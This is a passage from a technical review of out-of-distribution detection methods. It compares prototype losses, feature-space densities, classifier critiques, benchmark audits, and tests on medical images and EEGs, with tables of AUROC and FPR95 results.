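where y is the correct class and τ is a temperature. The products are cosines of angles. With two classes and τ = 0.1, an input with cosines of 0.6 to its own prototype and 0.5 to the other has a loss of 0.31. Raising the first cosine to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.02. The supervised contrastive loss has a similar form but compares training examples with one another instead of with prototypes.

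CIDER uses one prototype per class and adds a dispersion loss that pushes the prototypes apart on the sphere. PALM uses several per class because one prototype may not cover all the ways a class can look. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that with six prototypes per class, some prototypes from different classes ended up in almost the same place. They counted 55 such collisions on CIFAR-100, for example between leopards and tigers.

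APEX sets the number of prototypes for each class before training. It fits mixtures of Gaussians to the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and uses the number that best balances fit against complexity. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. At test time, APEX divides the Mahalanobis distance to each class by a factor that grows with the quality of that class's prototypes. The table gives average FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the normal data.

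| Method | Training | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | Cross-entropy | 83.6% | 87.2% |
| SSD+ (Mahalanobis distance) | Contrastive | 67.2% | 82.2% |
| kNN+ (nearest neighbour) | Contrastive | 60.2% | 78.3% |
| CIDER | One prototype per class | 47.0% | 77.9% |
| PALM | Six prototypes per class | 33.4% | 66.5% |
| APEX | Adaptive number of prototypes | 29.3% | 63.3% |

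Using several prototypes per class helped more than carefully choosing the number for each class. Peng and colleagues got a far-OOD result of 30.8% when they assigned the chosen numbers to the wrong classes, and 30.1% with the right assignment but without the final adjustment for prototype quality. This difference of 0.7 percentage points was smaller than the variation between runs.

In Müller and Hein's results, nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 67.8% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 47.0% on one trained with a supervised contrastive loss. Mahalanobis distance without normalisation failed almost completely on the contrastive network, with an FPR95 of 95.5%, which normalisation reduced to 44.5%. A loss that does not depend on the length of the features leaves that length free to vary, so a detector that uses it can do very badly.

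### When training removes the useful directions

Compact classes can also hurt detection if the network produces them by keeping only what distinguishes the known classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, using data from a single visual domain, such as satellite images or microscope slides. The classes in such a dataset share a camera and style, so cross-entropy does not encourage the network to represent either. In six of the eight datasets, the features varied in about as many effective directions as there were classes, although each feature vector had 2,048 entries.

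A photograph from another domain projects onto the same few class directions and can land close to a known class. Yang and colleagues prove that if normal and novel features both have little energy outside those directions and are similar within them, then nearest-neighbour, softmax and energy scores must have similar distributions for the two groups. Mahalanobis distance can amplify directions with little variance, but the regularisation needed to invert the covariance matrix Σ limits how much. In most of their tests, though, novel features had slightly more energy outside the class directions than normal ones, so training had weakened the signal but not removed it.

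DINOv2, which learned from varied images without class labels, had the opposite weakness. Its FPR95 was 1.1% on images from other domains but 81.2% on unseen classes from the same domain. Yang and colleagues therefore train the classifier both to do its usual task and to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes, then discard DINOv2 after training. On images from other domains, the added task lowered FPR95 by an average of 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 for ViM and 12.9 for nearest-neighbour distance.

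### Scaling pretrained networks

Pretraining on more varied data can improve the features without a special loss. In Müller and Hein's tests, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 40.1% with a SwinV2 network trained only on ImageNet and 26.7% with one pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. With a ConvNeXtV2 network, the same change lowered FPR95 from 37.5% to 21.0%.

Barkley and colleagues asked whether better pretrained features also make the choice of detector less important. They kept each network frozen and used only unlabelled ID data to fit two very different detectors. One fitted a single Gaussian to all the features and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance. The other, ReSCOPED, trained a small diffusion model on the features, used it to compute SCOPED's ratio for each input, and flagged inputs whose ratio was unusual. They tested 59 network-task pairs, 51 in vision and 8 in language.

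The table shows AUROCs for three sizes of the image network DINOv3 and three of the language model Qwen3. The ImageNet-200 row averages two near-OOD sets. The OOD inputs are user requests with an unfamiliar purpose for CLINC150, and text from sources other than film reviews for SST.

| Test | Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (DINOv3) | Gaussian | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
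| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (DINOv3) | ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD (DINOv3) | Gaussian | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD (DINOv3) | ReSCOPED | 0.614 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| CLINC150 (Qwen3) | Gaussian | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| CLINC150 (Qwen3) | ReSCOPED | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.900 |
| SST (Qwen3) | Gaussian | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |
| SST (Qwen3) | ReSCOPED | 0.764 | 0.876 | 0.949 |

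With the largest networks, the two detectors differ by at most 0.005 in every row. The ImageNet-200 results are well below 1, so the detectors agree there not only because both reached the maximum. The gaps were larger with the older language model BERT, where ReSCOPED was better on CLINC150, by 0.815 to 0.791, and the Gaussian was better on SST, by 0.965 to 0.802.

These results do not show that scale improves detection in general. The table compares only two detectors on two families of network. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Gaussian got slightly worse with scale, falling from 0.997 to 0.983, and on SST the largest Qwen3 model did worse than BERT. Large pretrained networks were also probably trained on many images like the supposedly novel ones, so the tests measure whether the features separate the two datasets rather than how the network responds to something entirely new.

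This approach is practical because a frozen network already in use can supply the features. For the largest Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters), ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds and could flag a request before the model began to answer. A single Gaussian is even simpler and performed equally well in that setting.

### Generative models fitted to features

A more flexible density model than a Gaussian might describe the features better. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) trained diffusion models on features from CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50, and used the negative log-likelihood as the novelty score. The table compares this score's AUROC with that of nearest-neighbour distance on features from the same networks. The damaged images in the table have blur, noise and similar faults.

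| Normal / novel data | CLIP, likelihood | CLIP, neighbour | DINOv2, likelihood | DINOv2, neighbour | ResNet, likelihood | ResNet, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.859 | 0.978 | 0.762 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.841 | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.770 | 0.775 |
| CIFAR-10 / damaged CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.921 | 0.568 | 0.867 | 0.981 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.903 | 0.734 | 0.642 | 0.881 | 0.519 | 0.770 |
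| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.627 | 0.642 |

Computing likelihoods on features instead of pixels greatly reduces the likelihood paradox. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, pixel likelihoods from flows had AUROCs of about 0.1, while the three feature likelihoods score between 0.762 and 0.977. But with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the ResNet likelihood is barely better than chance at 0.519, and the DINOv2 likelihood is only 0.642. The diffusion models still gave many SVHN house numbers a high likelihood.

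Those failures come partly from the density model, because nearest-neighbour distance scores 0.770 and 0.881 on the same features. It beats likelihood in 11 of the table's 15 comparisons. Barkley and colleagues' single Gaussian also did better on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, scoring at least 0.983, though it used the newer DINOv3. A more flexible density model therefore does not necessarily give a better novelty score. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates still applies, because the choice of network determines which differences can affect the density.

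That choice explains much of the variation between columns. DINOv2's training makes its features insensitive to image damage, which helps it recognise objects but means that a likelihood computed from those features barely detects damaged images. The ResNet's features are sensitive to damage but separate similar classes poorly. No distance or density can recover a difference that the features omit. Li and colleagues examine this limit with an oracle in work covered in the next section.

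Bhuyan combines the three networks so that each can catch inputs the others miss. The method, EncMin2L, converts each network's likelihood into a rank among held-out normal inputs and uses the most abnormal rank. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it scored at least 0.94 on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and damaged images. No single network in the table did so on all three with either score.

Bhuyan proves that, at any fixed threshold, the combination catches at least as many novel inputs as its best member, but the proof lets the false-alarm rate rise. Three independent detectors that each reject 5% of normal inputs would together reject about 14%. To stay at 5%, the combination needs a stricter threshold, and it can then miss novel inputs that a member would catch on its own. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, EncMin2L scored 0.806 and CLIP alone scored 0.903.

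## What benchmarks show and where they mislead

A score computed from a classifier's features or logits cannot use a difference between inputs that the classifier does not represent. Li and colleagues argue that this limitation makes classifiers the wrong tool for OOD detection, and that a better formula for the score cannot fix it. Part of their argument relies on standard test sets, which several audits examined in 2026.

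### The argument against classifier-based scores

Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes, so it may not learn features that distinguish those classes from anything else. A network can tell cats from planes and trucks by fur or legs alone, for example, but dogs also have both. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the planes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

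A feature score measures how far an input's features are from the training features, and a logit score measures how unsure the classifier is which of its labels applies. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. An out-of-distribution image of a dog can have features typical of the cats in the training data, and an ordinary in-distribution photograph that shows two known objects can leave the classifier unsure. Li and colleagues conclude that such scores make errors that no post-hoc formula can remove.

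### The oracle and the error decomposition

To measure these errors, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that, unlike any real detector, learns from the features of both ID and OOD images. They treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as the error from indistinguishable features.

They then computed Mahalanobis distance using only the most helpful directions in feature space. To find these, they took the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the highest AUROC. The improvement over using all directions is the error from irrelevant features. For example, if Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75 with all directions and 0.85 with the best ones, and the oracle has 0.93, then 0.07 of the error comes from indistinguishable features, 0.10 from irrelevant ones and 0.08 from other causes.

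Keeping the best directions raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average across two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. But the best directions differed between OOD datasets. Those that helped a small vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD (photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000) made it worse at detecting textures and the iNaturalist photographs. Even the largest DINOv2 network, trained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5% from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD.

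Li and colleagues call that part of the error irreducible, but a nonlinear score can outperform a linear oracle. In the circle example, no straight line separates the centre B from the training points, so a linear oracle has an AUROC of 0.5, while distance to the circle has an AUROC of 1. The oracle could also be too optimistic, because it was trained and tested on images from the same OOD dataset and may have learned that dataset's style. In that case, part of its advantage over real detectors comes from recognising the style rather than detecting novelty.

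### Label uncertainty

Li and colleagues tested logit scores on ID images that make a classifier uncertain and OOD images that don't. Networks were much more uncertain about ImageNet photographs with several valid labels than about other ID photographs, and logit scores separated the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were as confident about OOD pictures of striped textures as about ID images, so every logit score performed at about chance.

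Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and three other logit scores also averaged over 60%. With softmax probability, the largest DINOv2 network did better than average but still classified 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD images and 48.0% of texture images as in-distribution.

The detectors did even worse on a test with text. Using a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, they accepted about 95% of the examples in SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, as in-distribution. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data and differs in style, so the classifier's high confidence may be justified.

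### Remedies that did not remove the problem

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the CIFAR-10 tests but not on MNIST. It also lowered the network's accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted images of the known classes, such as noisy or foggy photographs and photographs from other collections. This loss would outweigh the better detection for a user who needs the classifier to recognise such images.

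An extra class for OOD inputs worked only when the outliers used in training resembled those in the test. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but missed hamsters and mice.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how uncertain the network's weights are given limited training data. With unlimited in-distribution data, this uncertainty would vanish, but out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. In a small experiment with planes, dogs and trucks, detection worsened as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a single network.

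### Why p(x) is not enough

Generative models don't depend on class labels, but Li and colleagues argue that they also estimate the wrong quantity. Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs, q(x) the density of OOD inputs and π the share of inputs that are OOD. Bayes' rule gives

p(OOD | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)).

A generative model of the training data estimates only p(x), but the chance that an input is OOD also depends on q(x), the density of OOD inputs. Suppose a fraction π = 0.1 of inputs are OOD and p(x) = 0.1. If q(x) = 0.9, the input has a 50% chance of being OOD. If q(x) = 0.009, the chance is about 1%. Ranking inputs by −log p(x) gives the right order when q is constant, that is, when OOD inputs are spread evenly over input space. What counts as evenly spread depends on how we represent the inputs, as Le Lan and Dinh's work on coordinates implies.

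A more accurate density can make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD inputs with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the correct ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model with its mean far to the left fits the ID data badly but gives 0.921, because it ranks inputs by how far right they are. However, it scores higher only because we chose it knowing where the OOD inputs lie. If the OOD mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct density would still give 0.855.

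When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance in a Gaussian model of ImageNet features with an identity matrix, the model fitted in-distribution data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

### When detection is learnable

Learnability theory studies whether a procedure can approach the best possible detector as its training data grow. Lee and Kang (2026) write in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that theory gives no general guarantee of this, citing a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues. A rule fitted against one OOD distribution may fail on another.

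Some restriction is needed on which distributions count as OOD, because otherwise every detector has an OOD source it misses entirely. Any detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts some region of input space, so it also accepts every input from a source that produces inputs only from that region.

Overlap between ID and OOD inputs creates a further problem. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. Between 0.5 and 1 the two densities are equal, so the best classification depends on which source is more common, and we cannot learn that from ID data, however much we have. If the OOD inputs instead fell between 2 and 3, a detector could accept everything between the smallest and largest training input. With n training inputs, it would wrongly reject an average of 2/(n + 1) of ID inputs and accept no OOD inputs. Detection is learnable here because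 we know that the two ranges don't overlap and that the ID data fill a single interval.

### Three replies

One reply to Li and colleagues is that few users need to detect every possible shift. A factory needs to find scratches and dents, and a hospital may know which recording errors are likely. The critique rules out a general guarantee, but detectors could still work on a restricted class of shifts. Li and colleagues accept that an extra OOD class can work when its examples represent future inputs, but they doubt this is realistic for applications like autonomous driving.

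Another reply is that pretraining on broad data gives a network features its final classes don't require. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks and found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers were generally better at detection. They call extensive pretraining a useful intervention. But AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. Those networks had already learned features from the ImageNet-OOD images, even though the images belong to none of their final classes.

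The third reply is that detectors do well on the standard tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives the lowest FPR95 among 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02, a large and accurate vision transformer, as 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 5.8% on OpenImage-O, 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. These rates are far below the averages that Li and colleagues report for logit scores. However, each is the result of the best detector for that test, which a user without OOD examples could not pick out, and EVA02 was also trained on ImageNet-21K. The strength of this reply therefore depends on what the tests measure.

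### OpenOOD and the near–far split

OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 as the far-OOD sets. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The benchmark also provides separate OOD data for choosing a detector's settings.

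The split between near-OOD and far-OOD datasets doesn't always match difficulty. In the EVA02 results, Textures, a far-OOD dataset, had a higher FPR95 (21.2%) than NINCO, a near-OOD dataset (16.9%). Some Textures images contain ImageNet objects, which may account for part of the difference.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) sorts test sets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data, measured with CLIP features. SVHN is mid for networks trained on CIFAR images but far for those trained on Tiny ImageNet. The paper compares 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained in three ways and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. It measures how many OOD inputs remain among the accepted ones as the detector accepts fewer inputs.

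On the convolutional network, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near-OOD data. Scores that use the geometry of the features did best on far-OOD data, such as fDBD and CTM, which compares features with class averages. On the vision transformer, most of the best scores measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, eight scores were statistically tied on the transformer's far-OOD data when the OOD data was split into two groups. Splitting it into three groups left one best score in the mid group and two in the far group.

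Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work well from the geometry of a network's training features, such as how tightly each class clusters. Their method, trained on data from VGG-13, recommended about eight scores for each ResNet-18. The gap between the best score on each list and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. Much of this gain comes from trying eight scores instead of one, since random lists of the same length also beat the fixed choice, though by less. On 47 ImageNet networks, random lists did about as well as the predicted ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that no detector was best on all 56 of their networks, and users therefore still have no reliable way to choose one.

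### Dataset identity passing for novelty

Some detectors use OOD data to set a constant or to combine several scores. Researchers usually test such a detector on other images from the same OOD dataset, which can't show whether it has learned to recognise that dataset instead of novelty in general. To measure the difference, Lee and Kang split every OOD dataset in half. In the usual protocol, the detector learns from one half of a dataset and is tested on the other half. In the held-out protocol, it learns from the other OOD datasets and is tested on the same images.

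The table gives average AUROCs for both protocols, applied to 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The first row shows a fixed score that uses no OOD data and compares the smallest class distance with the variance of all class distances. The middle rows show combinations of 13 summary statistics, and the last row shows a linear rule fitted to all the features.

| What the detector fits using OOD data | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
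|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear rule, 13 statistics | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Small neural network, 13 statistics | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.876 | 0.798 |
| Linear rule, all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the linear rule on all features appears to beat the fixed score by 0.098, but the gain is only 0.025 when the test dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 0.137 becomes a loss of 0.061 when the test dataset is new.

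The inflation depends on whether the detector can identify which class an input is near. The number of fitted parameters does not explain it, since the linear rule on all features has only about 1,000 parameters and loses more than the small neural network, which has about 140,000. Lee and Kang fitted a rule to an input's distances from all the classes. Sorting the distances first, which hides the classes they belong to, reduced the inflation on every network. Without sorting, a rule can learn, for example, that a dataset of textures falls near a few particular classes, and it then recognises textures and little else.

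Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation data did not inflate results, so the audit does not undermine detectors tuned that way. The audit is relevant to Li and colleagues' oracle, because that oracle is also a linear rule fitted to the features of the OOD dataset used to test it.

### Trained classes in a near-OOD test

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a mistake in a test on scanned documents. The detector switches off different sets of attention heads in a transformer, records how the output changes, and applies Mahalanobis distance to the resulting 77 numbers. The test used memos as the near-OOD class, but both the network's training data and the documents used to fit the detector included memos, so treating them as normal was correct.

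Balachandran then retrained the network without memos, and the AUROC rose to 0.911. A linear classifier given the correct labels separated the leaked memos perfectly, while the best detector fitted without OOD labels scored below 0.65. In a controlled test, checking for this pattern identified 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

The pattern appeared in only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets and networks, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. Balachandran attributes that case to the difficulty of the pair, so there is no sign that the standard tests share the mistake. Across 19 clean settings in the corrected tests, the detector did not meaningfully improve on plain Mahalanobis distance between features.

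### OOD images inside ImageNet

Most large-scale tests use ImageNet's validation set as their ID data, but some of its images belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 images without a class. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, two annotators independently reviewed each of these images using a description from a language model, reverse image search and comparisons with similar ImageNet classes. A third joined them to settle disagreements. They confirmed 655 images as OOD, found a valid ImageNet object in 962 and could not decide on 980. One of the OOD images is labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet but shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish.

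These errors barely distort ordinary tests, because the 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set. The images are more useful as a near-OOD test because they passed through the same selection process as the ID data. Images from another collection may differ in style, which a detector can exploit. With EVA02, the best FPR95 on these images was 65.0%, about four times the 16.9% on NINCO. This comparison exaggerates the effect of style, though, because these images all misled ImageNet's original annotators and are probably harder than typical novel images.

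*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also tests whether the features or the scores are at fault. The test uses networks that match images to text, and it flags an image that matches names outside ImageNet better than ImageNet's own class names. SigLIP2, one such network, had an FPR95 of 51.3% when a language model suggested the outside names and 6.0% when the test used the correct names of the 655 images. SigLIP2's features therefore contain most of the necessary information, but using it requires knowing what the novel objects are. This fits the claim by Li and colleagues that detectors can't identify the relevant features from ID data alone.

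### Artefacts that resemble what the network looks for

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small artefacts in medical and industrial images become harder to detect as they look less like the training data. One might expect the opposite. The name comes from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

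In one test, a network classified skin lesions as benign or malignant after training on photographs without ink marks or colour charts. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Across 40 detectors, average AUROC was lower for ink and charts whose colours didn't resemble the lesions than for those whose colours did, by 7.1 points with feature-based scores and 1.5 points with confidence-based scores. Most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours after Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts, so differences between the original photographs can't fully explain the gap.

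A chest X-ray experiment gives more direct evidence that the training task affects what a score detects. Anthony and colleagues trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and found that Mahalanobis distance detected added bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect.

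They attribute this to the wide variation of colour in the training data, which leads Mahalanobis distance to give colour little weight. Removing the five directions most sensitive to artefact colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. They found those directions using colour charts and tested the fix on ink marks, so the fix transferred to another kind of artefact. However, finding the directions still required OOD images.

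### Verdicts that depend on the reference sample

A detector's class averages come from a finite sample, and another sample would give slightly different scores. In a separate paper, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, redrew the reference data 200 times, with replacement, and recorded the standard deviation T of each input's score. They used the distance to the nearest class average, plus a penalty for lying too close to the overall average. Leaving out the penalty, the instability is approximately

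T(x) = σ(u) / √n,

where n is the number of reference examples in the nearest class and σ(u) is the standard deviation of that class in the direction u from its average to the input. The chance that a new sample changes the verdict is about Φ(−|s − λ| / T), where s is the score, λ the threshold and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose σ(u) is 2 and the score is 0.2 above the threshold. With 100 reference examples, T is 0.2 and the verdict has about a 16% chance of changing. With 400, T is 0.1 and the chance is about 2%. This matters for rare classes, which have few reference examples. In a set of skin images where class sizes ranged from 80 to 4,693, the full formula explained 92% of the variation in instability, but only 28% when Lee and Kang replaced each class's size with the average.

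Verdicts on far-OOD inputs are often the most stable, because these inputs tend to lie in directions where the classes vary little. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine of 11 common novelty scores were negatively correlated with instability, so a high score does not mean that the verdict is unstable. Setting aside the inputs with the highest Mahalanobis distances would leave verdicts that were 3–4% less stable on average than setting aside inputs at random would. A stable verdict can still be wrong, because a detector can make the same mistake with every reference sample.

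### A test on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested detectors on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity from the scalp. Their ID data were two-second segments from a hospital collection with over 2,300 patients. They made OOD data by applying five kinds of change to the test segments, each in three versions. These changes could happen by accident, such as using the wrong sampling rate, swapping channels or applying the wrong filter. The classifier judged whether an EEG was normal, and the generative model was a flow trained without labels.

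| Score | Uses | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | Classifier | 0.52 | 0.383 | 0.752 |
| Energy | Classifier | 0.51 | 0.391 | 0.684 |
| Likelihood | Generative model | 0.52 | 0.016 | 0.950 |
| Typicality | Generative model | 0.69 | 0.504 | 0.975 |
| SITN | Generative model | 0.90 | 0.604 | 0.998 |

SITN, which checks whether the flow turns an input into proper random noise, did best in all 15 conditions. Likelihood did worst when a filter removed the signal's high frequencies, because the smoother signal got a very high likelihood, much as simple images do. All these changes are covariate shifts, but they can still mislead the classifier. The wrong sampling rate cut its accuracy from 80.5% to about 54%.

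Softmax probability was still useful for predicting mistakes on unaltered segments, where rejecting uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. SITN's rejections raised it only to 80.8%. On an equal mixture of unaltered segments and segments with the wrong sampling rate, accuracy was 69.3% with softmax rejection, 80.7% with SITN and 84.1% with both. The results support Li and colleagues' distinction between label uncertainty and novelty, at least for this kind of shift. They also suggest using both signals, since a system can fail for either reason.

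### Base rates and the threshold

SITN had an AUROC of 0.989 for detecting segments with the wrong sampling rate. Bomatter and Gouk used only ID data to set its threshold for 1% false alarms. At that threshold, SITN rejected 1.5% of the unaltered test segments, and their results for the mixture imply that it caught about 99.5% of the altered ones. Those rates would be excellent if half of all segments were altered, as in the test. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 segments if alterations were rarer.

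| Share of segments altered | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,950 | 1,350 | 88% |
| 1% | 995 | 1,485 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,499 | 6% |

The AUROC is the same in every row, but if one segment in a thousand is altered, about 15 of every 16 alarms are false.

For half of the alarms to be correct at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. AUROC does not measure how many OOD inputs the detector would still catch at such a strict threshold. If 1.1% of ID inputs scored above every OOD input and the rest scored below every OOD input, the AUROC would be 0.989, yet any threshold with a false-alarm rate under 1.1% would miss every OOD input. A strict threshold is also hard to set, because only five of 5,000 ID calibration inputs would score above a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and a different sample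 could change the estimated threshold considerably.

Combining results across inputs can help when a fault affects many of them at once. A 20-minute EEG has 600 two-second segments. At the measured rates, SITN would flag about nine of them in an average normal recording and about 597 in one with the wrong sampling rate. A rule that raises an alarm only when most segments are flagged would easily separate these two cases, although false alarms may cluster in the recordings of unusual patients.
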